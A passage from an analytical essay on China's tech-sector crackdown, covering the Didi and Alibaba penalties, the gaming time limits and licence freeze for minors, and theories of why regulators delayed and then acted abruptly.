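Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts Didi's fine at "more than 4%" of annual revenue, which is close to the legal maximum but below it. That maximum comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, which permits a fine of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue in serious cases. The CAC also cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, but their limits are far lower. Some scholars nonetheless describe the fine as the highest the law allowed.

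The CAC did not publish its calculation. The revenue figures that Didi reported to investors make it possible to test the claim.

| Revenue used | Amount | 5% limit | Fine as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, 2020 | 141.7 billion yuan | 7.09 billion yuan | 5.7% |
| Whole company, 2021 | 173.8 billion yuan | 8.69 billion yuan | 4.6% |
| Ride-hailing and related services in China, 2021 | 160.5 billion yuan | 8.03 billion yuan | 5.0% |

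The fine cannot have been based on 2020 revenue, because it would then have exceeded the limit. It was about 660 million yuan below the maximum based on the whole company's 2021 revenue. But it almost exactly matches 5% of Didi's revenue from its main business in China, so the CAC probably left out foreign operations and smaller businesses and applied the highest rate.

On that reading, both descriptions are correct, because the CAC used the maximum rate but applied it to a narrower revenue figure than it might have. It also fined the two executives 1 million yuan each, the legal maximum for individuals.

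### How the two procedures compare

| | Alibaba (SAMR) | Didi (CAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to fine | 107 days | 384 days |
| Restrictions before the decision | None announced | No new users, apps removed |
| Published reasons | Detailed decision on the market, evidence and law | Short announcement and answers to questions |
| Chance to respond | Formal notice and right to a hearing, which Alibaba gave up | The CAC said it had "fully heard" Didi |
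| Rate of the fine | 4%, with a maximum of 10% | About 5%, with a maximum of 5% |
| Main law in force since | 2008 | November 2021 |
| Violations began | 2015 | June 2015 |

#### Published reasons

SAMR's decision allowed outsiders to check its argument. They could see which market it had chosen, what Alibaba had said in its defence and where the evidence was thin. Other platforms could also tell which contracts they needed to change.

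The CAC's statements were less useful because they gave exact numbers for the data but no evidence, and did not explain how the CAC had moved from a security review to a penalty for privacy violations. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School points out that the CAC opened a second case after the security review, so it is unclear which procedure produced which punishment. She adds that the CAC may have imposed further penalties without announcing them. The CAC did explain that it held the parent company responsible because Didi set the rules for all its Chinese businesses and supervised them through its own data committees.

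Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, doubts that the CAC had the authority to issue the fine alone. She reads the privacy law as letting the CAC coordinate the work and leaving enforcement to government departments such as SAMR. That reading is disputable because the law also gives the CAC some supervisory duties of its own.

#### Appeal

Alibaba had a right to appeal and Didi may have had one, but neither company appealed. Didi's position was weaker because the Data Security Law makes national security review decisions final. Didi's fine was a separate penalty, which a company can normally challenge, but Didi publicly accepted it.

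Alibaba's decision not to contest the fine is weak evidence of whether it thought SAMR was right. The state had recently stopped Ant's listing, and Alibaba depended on official goodwill in almost every part of its business. A company in that position would be unlikely to contest a fine it could easily pay. SAMR followed the procedure, but no judge reviewed its findings. Zhang warned in 2021 that weak court oversight created a risk of excessive enforcement and abuse of power.

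#### Proportionality

Alibaba's fine was high compared with those in other Chinese antitrust cases, but SAMR could justify it because the practice had lasted for years and affected a market that Alibaba dominated. SAMR also let the company trade normally during the investigation.

It is harder to judge whether Didi's fine was proportionate, because the most serious accusation is secret. If Didi had exposed sensitive information to a foreign government, even the maximum fine might have been reasonable, but the published violations include no transfer of data abroad. The earlier restrictions are more difficult to defend. A ban on new users might be justified while a regulator deals with an urgent danger, but this one lasted a year and a half, and the CAC let Didi keep handling existing customers' data throughout.

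#### Retroactive use of law

SAMR published guidelines on platform monopolies in February 2021, while it was investigating Alibaba, but it based the penalty on the 2008 Anti-Monopoly Law, which already covered exclusive deals. Alibaba therefore has no real complaint that the rules changed during the case.

Didi has a stronger complaint. The Personal Information Protection Law had been in force for less than nine months when the CAC fined the company for violations spanning seven years. Shi and other critics object that the CAC applied the law to conduct that came before it. The CAC answered that the violations had continued after the law took effect in November 2021. That is a reasonable basis for using the new law, but it does not justify counting the earlier years in the same penalty, and the CAC listed all seven years among its reasons for severity. It did not say how much of the data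 Didi had handled after the law took effect, so we cannot calculate what the fine would have been without the older conduct.

### Was Didi punished for defiance?

A common view is that SAMR followed the rules in punishing Alibaba, while the CAC punished Didi for ignoring its request. The difference in procedure and the timing both support this view. The CAC said Didi's violations began in 2015, but it opened its review two days after the company's listing. Accusations such as "feigning compliance" also concern Didi's attitude to officials more than its treatment of users.

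The CAC's account may be true. If it asked Didi to delay the listing because it feared for the security of the data, Didi's decision to list anyway would have increased the CAC's concern as well as its anger. The privacy violations were specific, and many would be illegal in other countries with strong privacy laws. But they do not explain why the CAC acted that week or why it wanted Didi out of New York. Most likely, Didi had broken privacy rules for years, and the CAC punished it so severely because of the listing.

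Politics affected Alibaba's case too. SAMR raided the company two months after Jack Ma's speech and shortly after a meeting of China's leaders had called for stronger antitrust enforcement. The exclusive deals had already been illegal for years, so the leadership's change of attitude probably decided when SAMR acted. The law still limited what SAMR could do and required it to give reasons. The CAC, which answers to a Party commission chaired by Xi, worked under looser limits and imposed its most damaging measures on Didi before publishing any evidence.

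## Did the gaming restrictions achieve what the state wanted?

The state wanted children to spend less time on online games, so it gave orders to game companies. The largest companies reported that they obeyed. The evidence that children now play much less is weaker, partly because a child can log in with an adult's account.

### The three-hour rule

On 30 August 2021 the NPPA, which licenses video games, issued a notice that took effect two days later. Companies could offer online games to people under 18 only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Xiao (2021), in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, compares this with the NPPA's 2019 notice, which had allowed children to play every day.

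| | From November 2019 | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 1.5 hours a day | None |
| Friday to Sunday | 1.5 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| Public holidays | 3 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| Permitted times | 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Total in an ordinary week | 10.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Play without proof of identity | A trial of up to an hour every 15 days | None |

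Xiao puts the old weekly limit at 13.5 hours because he counts three hours for each weekend day. According to most descriptions, the 2019 notice allowed three hours only on public holidays, which gives a limit of 10.5 hours.

Companies enforce the limit through real-name login, checking the identity each player registers with and shutting out anyone under 18 outside the permitted hours. The notice makes companies responsible for enforcement and does not punish children who get round the limit, as the Malay Mail (2021) pointed out. Local press and publication offices supervise the companies, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021).

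The NPPA explained that many parents had found the 2019 limits too lenient. It still allowed limited play because "some" teachers and parents thought moderate gaming acceptable. Earlier in August, a state newspaper had called online games "spiritual opium", and Tencent had voluntarily set limits stricter than the 2019 rules. The NPPA went further despite Tencent's voluntary limits and its size.

Beijing had some warning that such a rule might not work. South Korea had barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. since 2011, and researchers there found that the ban neither reduced internet use nor gave children more sleep. Less than a week before the Chinese notice, the South Korean government announced that it would abolish the ban.

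On 8 September the Party's publicity department, the NPPA and other agencies summoned Tencent, its smaller rival NetEase and other game companies, as China Daily reported. More than 200 companies pledged that month to regulate themselves.

### The licence freeze

The NPPA also stopped approving new games. It approved 87 in July 2021 and then none until 8 April 2022, when it approved 45 (announced on 11 April). Marketing-Interactive reported that the NPPA neither explained nor officially acknowledged the freeze. The NPPA had also halted approvals for about nine months in 2018, while the regulators were being reorganised.

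No company can sell a game in mainland China without this approval, so the NPPA could hurt the whole industry by not granting it. Unlike SAMR in the Alibaba case, the NPPA accused nobody and issued no decision that a company could challenge. Companies had to keep paying staff for games they could not sell, without knowing when the freeze would end.

They also had to guess what would satisfy the regulator, and some went well beyond the published rules. *China gaming firms toe the line*, a Reuters report (Ye, 2022), describes how Tencent, a major shareholder in one studio, asked it to remove English words from a game, avoid the colour red and drop words such as "headshots" and "death". The studio also delayed the game's release abroad, in case officials saw an overseas release as a way round Chinese rules. During the 2018 freeze, by contrast, some developers had released games overseas while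 they waited.

Companies could still submit games during the freeze, and officials regularly told them to change the content or the way they charged players. According to a memo to developers obtained by the South China Morning Post, games should promote "correct values" and an accurate understanding of Chinese history and culture. Sixth Tone reported that reviewers had also scored each game on such qualities since April 2021, and that a game scoring two or less out of five could not be sold. The freeze therefore gave officials more influence over the content of games, but this had little to do with how long children played them.

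Small companies were the most vulnerable to the freeze. Large ones could rely on their existing games, and Tencent's revenue from games in China rose 5% year on year in the third quarter of 2021. Its biggest hit, Honor of Kings, had been popular for six years, while most mobile games hold players' interest for two or three at most, as an analyst told S&P Global (2021). About 14,000 game-related businesses closed during the freeze, according to the registry company Tianyancha. That count includes advertising and merchandising firms, and some of the 14,000 would have closed anyway.

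Ye's report gives two explanations for the end of the freeze. Daniel Ahmad, an analyst at Niko Partners, thought companies had dealt with the regulators' concerns, since more than 5,000 companies had connected to the national system for checking players' identities and ages. An industry executive said officials wanted to protect jobs. Both explanations may be right, as the economy was weakening and the companies had already complied.

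TechNode noted that neither Tencent nor NetEase was on the April list. Tencent received no licence until September, when it got one for a free educational game. In November 2022 it received its first major licence in 18 months (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). Approvals also remained irregular that year, with 73 in September, none in October and 70 in November (Pan, 2022).

By 2023, licensing of domestic games was close to its rate before the freeze. The NPPA approved 1,075 games that year, 977 of them domestic, according to Fortune (2023). That is about 81 domestic games a month.

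### The draft rules of December 2023

On 22 December 2023 the NPPA published draft rules to limit the time and money players spend on online games. Companies would have had to stop rewarding people for logging in every day, cap how much players could add to their accounts and warn those who spent irrationally. Unlike the 2021 notice, which covered only minors, the draft applied to players in general.

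Tencent's shares closed down 12.4% and NetEase's 24.6% (Liu, 2023, *Tencent, NetEase Plunge as China Mulls Curbs on In-Game Spending*). Bloomberg calculated that the industry lost about US$80 billion in market value that day, more than half of it from Tencent.

The NPPA began to retreat the next day. It promised to "carefully study" public views, especially on Articles 17 and 18, which covered login rewards, spending limits and online duels between players. On Christmas Day it approved 105 games, including some from Tencent and NetEase.

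Within days the authorities had also removed Feng Shixin, the Party official who oversaw publishing, according to five unnamed sources quoted by Reuters. Lim (2024), in *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games*, notes that another newspaper suggested he had stepped down. If the authorities did remove him, they were treating the draft as an official's mistake.

The consultation closed on 22 January 2024. By the following morning, the NPPA had removed the draft rules from its website (Ye, 2024, *China regulator removes draft video game rules from website*), and game companies' shares rose.

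The 2021 children's rule survived but the 2023 draft did not, probably in large part because the draft would have cost gaming companies more. In September 2020 minors supplied only 4.8% of Tencent's receipts from games in China. NetEase put its share below 1% and declared itself "in full support" of the 2021 rule, according to Caixin's *Amid Tough New Rules on Minors Gaming, NetEase Says Less Than 1%* (2021). Its American shares rose about 5% that day. The 2023 draft threatened the small, repeated payments from adults on which free-to-play games depend, and it came when the economy was struggling and Beijing was trying to reassure private business.

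The three-hour rule is therefore weak evidence that Beijing will sacrifice a leading firm's main business, since Tencent and NetEase could easily do without the customers it took away. The licence freeze is stronger evidence because it threatened every company's future games and the NPPA kept it up for more than eight months.

### What the companies reported

According to figures Tencent published soon after the rule took effect, minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier (Tencent, 2021). Their share of receipts fell from 4.8% to 1.1%.

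Going by these figures, Tencent complied. But children's share of playing time fell by 89%, more than the rule's 71% cut in permitted hours. Some children may have given up Tencent's games, and others may have switched to adults' accounts, where their play would count as adult play unless Tencent detected it. Tencent acknowledged the problem and said it had improved its system for finding misused accounts.

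Xiao lists several other ways round the rule. Children could buy verified adult accounts online, play on foreign servers, or play offline games, which the rule did not cover. Some companies used facial recognition to catch children using adult accounts, but the notice did not require it.

### Whether children played less

The largest study found no sign that time limits reduced heavy gaming. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. Their main test, of the 2019 rule, covered more than seven billion hours of play in mainland China, from about 2.4 billion player profiles, over the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after it began.

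They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of a week. Its share rose from 0.77% of profiles in an average week to 0.88%. To compare the two periods they used an odds ratio. The odds of heavy play are the share of profiles that played heavily divided by the share that did not, and the ratio compares the odds after the rule with the odds before it:

(0.88 ÷ 99.12) ÷ (0.77 ÷ 99.23) ≈ 1.14

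A ratio of 1 would mean no change. The researchers had preregistered the test, recording their method before they obtained the data, and had decided in advance that only a ratio of 2.0, a doubling of the odds, would matter in practice. The increase was far smaller than that, and Russia, Poland, Sweden and several other countries had larger increases in the same weeks, so the rule probably did not cause the rise.

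Prompted by the journal's reviewers, they also looked at the 11 weeks before and after 1 September 2021. This check was not preregistered and used data separate from the seven billion hours.

| | Before 2019 rule | After 2019 rule | Before 2021 rule | After 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts playing heavily in a week | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average weekly play per account | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

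Play again went up, but the records do not give players' ages, and most players are adults. If minors accounted for 6.4% of play in these games, as they had in Tencent's, and all of them had stopped in September 2021, average weekly play would have fallen by only about five minutes, assuming the number of accounts stayed the same. The average rose by 13 minutes, but a small increase among adults could have produced that rise even if all minors had stopped playing. Zendle and colleagues recognise this problem but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, a stronger conclusion about minors than their data can support.

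The records also cover only one part of the industry, mainly games from small developers. Many small studios could not afford identity checks as thorough as Tencent's, and regulators would struggle to inspect every studio. Children shut out of Tencent's games may have moved to smaller ones, in which case Tencent's figures could be accurate even if the total time children spent playing fell little. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it.

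A much smaller study, *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), asked children directly and found that their play time fell. It surveyed 459 rural adolescents in September 2021 and again in March and September 2022, and used a smartphone addiction questionnaire to divide them into two groups.

| Average weekly play | September 2021 | March 2022 | September 2022 |
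|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as addicted (151 children) | 3.52 hours | 3.19 hours | 2.63 hours |
| Not scored as addicted (308 children) | 2.71 hours | 2.67 hours | 2.36 hours |

Play fell by about 25% in the first group and 13% in the second. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the policy, but their study had no comparison group of children unaffected by the rule, so the fall may have had other causes, such as the children being a year older. The children also reported their own playing time, and some may have been reluctant to admit breaking the limit.

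The first survey took place after the rule came into force, so the study has no data on how much children played before it, and if the rule worked at once, the data leave out its main effect. In that survey, the children classified as addicted averaged more than the legal three hours, which suggests that some were evading the limit or playing games it did not cover.

The fall in addiction scores is also weak evidence for the policy. The addicted group's average fell from 41.4 to 29.6, while the other group's rose slightly. Children selected for unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average when retested, even without any help.

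National figures cited by Yang and colleagues also suggest that minors played less. The share who played for under three hours a week rose from 68% in 2021 to 75% in 2022. A quarter therefore still played for at least three hours, a year after the state barred companies from offering minors more than three hours in an ordinary week.

Children's gaming probably fell somewhat, but by much less than Tencent's figures suggest. That alone would not show that the policy worked, because the NPPA's stated concern was children's daily life, studies and healthy development. According to a report that Yang and colleagues cite, minors tended to turn to short videos when they could not play games. In Yang and colleagues' own survey, social anxiety barely changed and impulsivity did not change significantly.

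Alibaba's compliance did more to achieve the state's aim than Tencent's did, because SAMR mainly wanted exclusive deals to end, while the gaming rule also depended on families. Nearly half of the children whom Yang and colleagues scored as addicted had no smartphone of their own, and many children played on a relative's phone, sometimes under that relative's identity. Children could therefore still play Tencent's games even if the company blocked every account registered to a child.

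## Why did the state tolerate these firms for years and then act within months?

JD.com, a rival online retailer, complained to the antitrust authorities in 2015 that Alibaba was forcing merchants to choose between the two companies. In 2017 it sued for 1 billion yuan in damages. The authorities did not open an antitrust case until December 2020, and then finished it in 107 days. Regulators also supervised payments, online lending and mergers lightly for years before suddenly changing course.

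### Growth came first

China's growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and its leaders wanted an economy less dependent on exports and investment. They saw internet companies as a new source of growth. In 2015 the State Council launched Internet Plus, a plan to bring cloud computing and data analysis into older industries, and ministries and local governments added their own measures. As Zhang notes, the State Council's annual reports from 2018 to 2020 called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platform companies. The last report came out in May 2020, seven months before SAMR raided Alibaba.

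Companies learned to start first and seek approval later. When Alipay began holding buyers' money until their goods arrived, the law did not clearly cover this service, and Jack Ma said he would go to jail if someone had to. The PBOC recognised online payment companies only in 2010. In 2013 Alibaba offered Alipay users a money market fund, Yu'e Bao, which paid more than bank deposits and grew very fast. The PBOC at first supported the fund as a way to liberalise the financial market, and did not limit it until 2017. Ride-hailing companies operated in a legal grey area until the central government legalised them in 2016.

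Lizhi Liu, a political economist at Georgetown University, suggests in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu* that local governments may have helped private business most by doing nothing, because this left markets room to grow. If she is right, some of the delay was sensible policy. A stricter central bank might have closed Alipay before anyone knew how useful it would be. But the argument is weaker for tolerating Alibaba's exclusive deals, which kept newer companies from growing.

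### Lobbying

The companies also worked to keep the rules light. China spent five years preparing its E-Commerce Law, which it passed in August 2018. Early drafts emphasized regulation over development. Internet companies took part in the drafting and paid for academics' projects and conferences, while Alibaba and Tencent sent reports to the top leaders. Xi and the premier, Li Keqiang, endorsed the companies' view that the law should help the industry develop, and the final version dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties.

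The companies had much less influence over the Cybersecurity Law. Leaders treated it as a matter of national security, and officials drafted it in a year with little negotiation. Lobbying therefore worked best when the leadership was already sympathetic.

Zhang writes that political connections also protected technology companies. The companies let politically connected investors, including relatives of senior leaders and state-owned funds, buy shares early. An agency that punished such a company would also hurt those investors, so officials hesitated to act without a clear signal from above. The companies also hired former regulators, who knew how decisions were made and whom to approach.

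Lobbying continued after the crackdown began. SAMR's draft guidelines of November 2020 would have let it skip defining the market in difficult antitrust cases. The final version, published three months later, dropped that provision and gave companies more ways to justify their conduct. Even during the harshest months, companies could win changes to a general rule, although they had little hope of stopping a case against them.

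### Why regulators held back

Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so restricting an industry that the leadership favoured was a personal risk. Officials who waited were unlikely to suffer unless a crisis broke out. Yan (2025), reviewing Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire*, adds that corruption had long discouraged officials from enforcing the rules. Xi's campaign against corruption then made many of them avoid decisions altogether, a habit known as "lazy governance".

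The antitrust authorities were also understaffed. Before 2018, the agency responsible for abuses such as exclusive deals had only about a dozen people working on antitrust. Regulators handled complaints about exclusive deals under weaker laws on unfair competition and e-commerce. The maximum fines under those laws were low, and companies paid them and kept making the deals.

Mergers raised a separate legal problem. China restricts foreign investment in internet services, so many of its technology companies use a structure called a variable interest entity, or VIE. An offshore company sells shares to foreign investors and uses contracts, rather than ownership, to control the Chinese company that holds the operating licences and to collect its profits. Regulators had never clearly declared this arrangement legal or illegal. The antitrust authority preferred not to review mergers involving VIEs,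 because approving one might have made it seem to accept the structure. Alibaba and Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the authority.

This uncertainty explains the unreported mergers but not why the state tolerated exclusive deals, Alibaba's main offence, which the antitrust law already covered. The growth policy and officials' caution explain that tolerance better.

Peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to each other online, showed the harm that delayed regulation could do. The number of Chinese lending sites rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, while it was unclear which regulator was responsible for them. The banking regulator introduced comprehensive rules in 2016, after the lending site Ezubao had collapsed. By late 2020 the authorities had closed nearly the whole industry. Investors, many of them ordinary savers, lost about 800 billion yuan, according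 to a DigiChina forum of China specialists (2023). The central bank had seen one form of online finance go wrong before it turned to Ant.

### Zhang's theory

Zhang's 2021 paper explains both the delay and the sudden change through the relations among four players: the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. She thinks they produce a cycle:

1. The leaders decide that an industry matters for growth. They have great power but little time or technical knowledge, so they leave the details to regulators.
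2. The regulators see that the leaders favour the industry and do little. They also have little reason to send bad news upwards, because it might conflict with official policy or reflect badly on them.
3. The companies exploit gaps in the rules and play agencies off against each other. Problems build up.
4. Members of the public complain, but censorship keeps much of their anger from spreading. The leaders learn how serious the problems are only when a crisis threatens financial or social stability.
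5. The leaders demand action. Every agency now wants to show loyalty and gain authority, so regulators who had done too little begin to do too much.

Courts could slow the last step by overturning weak decisions, but Chinese companies rarely challenge an agency in court. They usually apologise and adapt. Zhang contrasts this with the United States, where companies frequently sue regulators.

Her theory also helps explain why the crackdown began with finance. Merchants and shoppers harmed by an online retailer are scattered and poorly organised, whereas Ant's expansion into lending threatened state-owned banks, which were powerful enough to press their case. The PBOC had been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018, and it had its own reason to persist, since it might have to rescue banks if loans went bad.

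### An on-off controller with old information

Zhang compares Chinese regulation to what engineers call "bang-bang" control, in which a controller switches between two settings, such as a heater that is either fully on or off. Such a heater can keep a room comfortable if its thermometer is accurate and quick. If the reading arrives late, the room gets too hot before the heater turns off and too cold before it turns on again.

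An invented example shows how this could happen in regulation. Suppose a score measures the harm companies cause, and leaders want to keep it at or below 50. The score rises by 5 points a quarter under lax regulation and falls by 15 under harsh regulation. Leaders choose harsh regulation whenever the latest reported score is above 50, but each report is two quarters old.

| Quarter | Actual score at the start | Score in the latest report | Setting chosen |
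|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | Lax |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | Lax |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | Lax |
| 4 | 65 | 55 | Harsh |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | Harsh |
| 6 | 35 | 65 | Harsh |
| 7 | 20 | 50 | Lax |
| 8 | 25 | 35 | Lax |

In quarter 6 the harm is already well below the limit, but the leaders continue the harsh policy because they are reading the worst report so far. When the score reaches 20, the policy is probably also stopping useful business, so the low score isn't clearly a success. The score then rises again and keeps cycling between 20 and 65.

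With up-to-date reports, the same two settings would keep the score between 40 and 55. If the reports were still late but the harsh setting lowered the score by only 5 points a quarter, the score would move between 40 and 65. In this example, the delay lets the harm grow for longer, and delay combined with a very strong remedy makes the policy go much too far.

### From the 2021 paper to *High Wire*

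Zhang first summed up her theory as HAPAM, which stood for a hierarchical system, adaptable leaders, parochial regulators, astute companies and a mute public. In the version published in the Harvard International Law Journal in 2022, she changed the name to HAPPY, now describing companies as "pliant" and the public as having to "yelp" to be heard. This put more emphasis on companies' obedience, which was easier to see after a year and a half of enforcement.

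In *High Wire* she replaced these labels with the dynamic pyramid model, which has three parts. Hierarchy is the structure, with the leaders at the top, followed by regulators, companies, and then the consumers and small businesses that use platforms. Volatility is the swing of policy from lax to harsh and back. Fragility is the result, because harsh measures cause damage that the leaders did not intend and often discover late.

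The main addition was the third part, which extends the theory to what happens after a crackdown. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that regulators had meant well but acted so heavy-handedly that they frightened investors, and the government then had to ease off. Yeo, in a review of *High Wire* for *Pacific Affairs*, describes the three parts as a loop: centralised power produces erratic enforcement, which destroys confidence in the market, and officials use the loss of confidence to justify more intervention.

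### Did the leaders lack information?

The theory is persuasive about regulators, who had good reasons to wait and then to rush, but less convincing about what the leaders knew. Xi had received the companies' reports on the E-Commerce Law. Drafting of the data security and personal information laws had begun in 2018, and in 2019 the State Council published a detailed plan for the "healthy" development of platform companies. According to a Leiden University lecturer in the DigiChina forum, the plan included many of the later measures, and anyone paying attention would have seen the crackdown coming.

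Platforms can also give the state information it would otherwise lack. According to *The Digital Dilemma* (2025), the state learns how people view its policies from their activity on social media and other digital services. In Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, the political scientists Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo describe Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the Chinese state. That partnership gave leaders another reason to tolerate the companies, even if they knew about the problems.

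The leaders probably knew that online platforms caused trouble but gave growth a higher priority. They may have known much less about technical matters, such as how little of Ant's lending Ant itself funded. The shift to action would then reflect both late information about some problems and a change in priorities. These causes are difficult to tell apart from outside, and they call for different remedies, since better reporting would help only with late information.

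Policy also did not return fully to its pre-2020 state. Several DigiChina contributors expected supervision to stay stricter than before even as the crackdown eased. Ant's lending business did remain under the control of financial regulators, and the law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) describes platform regulation as "increasingly stringent". Sudden shocks became rarer after 2022, but many of the new laws and powers remained, so the image of a pendulum fits changes in how intensely China enforced its rules much better than changes in the rules themselves.

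### Campaign-style enforcement

In campaign-style enforcement, many agencies act intensively for a short period after a signal from the top leadership. The Communist Party relied on mass campaigns before it had a working state, and later leaders used similar methods against crime, corruption and pollution. A campaign can overcome the caution that ordinarily keeps officials from acting.

The signals in 2020 came in quick succession. In the days after Ma's speech, a newspaper linked to the PBOC published three commentaries answering his arguments. On 31 October Liu He's financial committee decided that similar financial activities should face the same regulation, whatever kind of company carried them out. On 11 December the Politburo, the Party's main leadership group, made stronger antitrust enforcement a priority and warned against the excessive expansion of capital. SAMR raided Alibaba less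 than two weeks later.

SAMR announced the investigation in a single sentence on its website. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% the next trading day and rose by about 7% when the fine came in April. Zhang told Hendrix that the agency had not made surprise announcements like this before, and she believes it meant to damage Alibaba's reputation. SAMR may also have wanted to warn other companies. Whatever its motive, it inflicted a large loss on Alibaba's shareholders before proving anything.

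Once the leadership's attitude was clear, each agency could gain power by reviving and using old complaints and unfinished rules in its own field, even without a plan shared with the others. SAMR had been studying competition among internet companies since 2019. Much of the work had taken years, but officials gained permission to act, and a reason to hurry, within weeks.

The method had critics in China too. A Peking University research group recommended avoiding campaign-style supervision and thought that monopoly might not be a prominent problem among Chinese platforms, according to Pekingnology's *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*. The group's view of monopoly is hard to reconcile with SAMR's figures for Alibaba, but even someone who thinks the fine was justified can object to years of tolerance followed by a rush of enforcement.

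### The 2018 reforms

Zhang's theory explains why many agencies acted at once, but not why they acted so differently. The theory of domain-specific centralization addresses that difference. The term means concentrating regulatory power over one field, such as antitrust or data security, in one or a few agencies, without creating a single regulator for the whole internet industry.

Three measures show how centralized a field is. It is more centralized when fewer agencies have to agree before anything happens, when the leading agency is freer to decide without interference from a parent ministry or other departments, and when Party and government are more closely joined.

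In March 2018 the Party began a reorganisation that affected more than 80 central Party and state bodies. It changed all three fields:

- **Finance.** The government merged the banking and insurance regulators, which reduced the number of main financial agencies from four to three. The PBOC took over the drafting of major banking and insurance rules, and Liu He's committee, created in 2017, coordinated the agencies. The CSRC still controlled share listings.
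- **Antitrust.** Three agencies had divided the work. One dealt with prices, one with mergers and one with other agreements and abuses. SAMR took over all of it, although its antitrust bureau remained part of a large ministry with other priorities.
- **Data security.** The Party turned a committee on internet policy into a permanent commission chaired by Xi. The CAC became its executive office and took the lead on data as well as online content.

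| | Finance | Antitrust | Data security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that had to agree after 2018 | Three | One | One |
| Freedom to decide | Greater than before, but limited by other agencies | Medium | High |
| Party and government | Largely separate | Largely separate | Merged |
| Degree of centralization | Low | Moderate | High |
| Expected enforcement | Abrupt and poorly coordinated | Orderly and based on published rules | Fast, harsh and secretive |
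| Case | Ant | Alibaba | Didi |

According to the theory, the 2018 reforms made a crackdown easier to carry out but did not cause it. Without them, enforcement would probably have been slower and agencies would have obstructed each other more.

### Testing the theory against the cases

The Ant case fits well because the CSRC and the PBOC were working against each other. A single financial regulator would have had to settle that conflict before investors applied for shares. The Alibaba case also fits, because SAMR gave detailed reasons and used an established law. SAMR treated Meituan similarly, which suggests that the Alibaba case was not an exception.

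The CAC was as secretive and severe with Didi as the theory suggests, but only partly as fast. It restricted the company within days of its listing but took more than three times as long as SAMR to impose a fine. A powerful agency can impose restrictions quickly, but it may have little reason to finish the case once those restrictions are hurting the company.

A bigger difficulty is that the reforms help explain how each agency acted, but not when. SAMR had full responsibility for antitrust from 2018 but did not open a case against Alibaba until the end of 2020. The agency's structure hardly changed in those two and a half years, but the leaders' attitude did.

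Counting agencies also misses conflicts within them. SAMR may have been less united than its place in the table suggests. According to Yeo, rivalries between its officials continued after 2018 and weakened the new agency.

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of centralization from the wishes of the leaders. Xi chairs the commission above the CAC, so data security was both the most centralized field and one in which he took a direct interest. Either fact could explain the severity of Didi's treatment. The companies' conduct also differed, since Didi had ignored a request to delay its listing and Alibaba had done nothing comparable. The theory has only one example at each level of centralization, and almost any three outcomes could be made to fit some pattern.

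Responsibility for the rights of delivery riders and drivers stayed divided among several agencies, and leaders' statements of concern produced little enforcement. This is some evidence that divided responsibility mattered, unless the leaders simply cared less about labour rights. The tutoring ban suggests instead that a fragmented bureaucracy did not stop the leaders when they wanted something badly enough. The ban needed many ministries and every local government, but most of the industry closed after the Party and the State Council issued one order.

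### The dispute over motives

Neither theory identifies what the leaders wanted. Scholars and commentators have suggested four broad aims beyond addressing financial risk and other concerns specific to each case.

#### Party control

Many observers believe the Party wanted to show private companies who was in charge. Alibaba and Tencent controlled payments, news, entertainment and personal data on a scale no Chinese private company had reached before. State bodies later bought special management shares in some internet companies. These holdings are small, often about 1%, but carry board or veto rights. They gave officials more influence inside the companies than they would have needed to stop a few abuses.

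The Leiden lecturer accepts that control was part of the aim but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because it leaves unclear why Tencent and Didi suffered if the target was Jack Ma, and what the Party wanted control for. Xi's government might answer the second question with its belief, described by Kojima in *Politics under Xi Jinping*, that a disciplined Party directing government and industry from the centre can create a fairer market and prevent corruption. On that view, control and regulation are hardly separate aims.

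Zhang told Hendrix that most of the crackdown came from "genuine regulatory concern", though she also thought Ant's offering had persuaded leaders that the industry was out of control. Yan finds her "quite diplomatic" about Xi's role. The details of the rules partly support Zhang, because a leader who wanted only obedience would not have needed a 30% minimum for joint loans. But fear of losing control better explains why so many companies came under pressure at once.

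#### Common prosperity

"Common prosperity" is the Party's slogan for reducing inequality. Inequality was a real concern, since the richest 1% of Chinese people held about a third of the country's wealth, according to a 2016 Peking University study that Zhang cites. During the crackdown, officials pressed platforms to charge small merchants less and to treat drivers and couriers better. Some scholars also think the leaders wanted to win public support before the 2022 Party congress.

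The actions fit the aim of common prosperity unevenly. The tutoring ban and Meituan's refunds to restaurants were at least meant to serve it, but Alibaba's fine did not compensate merchants. Better protection for couriers would have helped poorer workers most directly, but this area had the least enforcement. Common prosperity probably made the crackdown more popular and influenced some of its demands, without being its main cause.

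#### Rivalry with the United States

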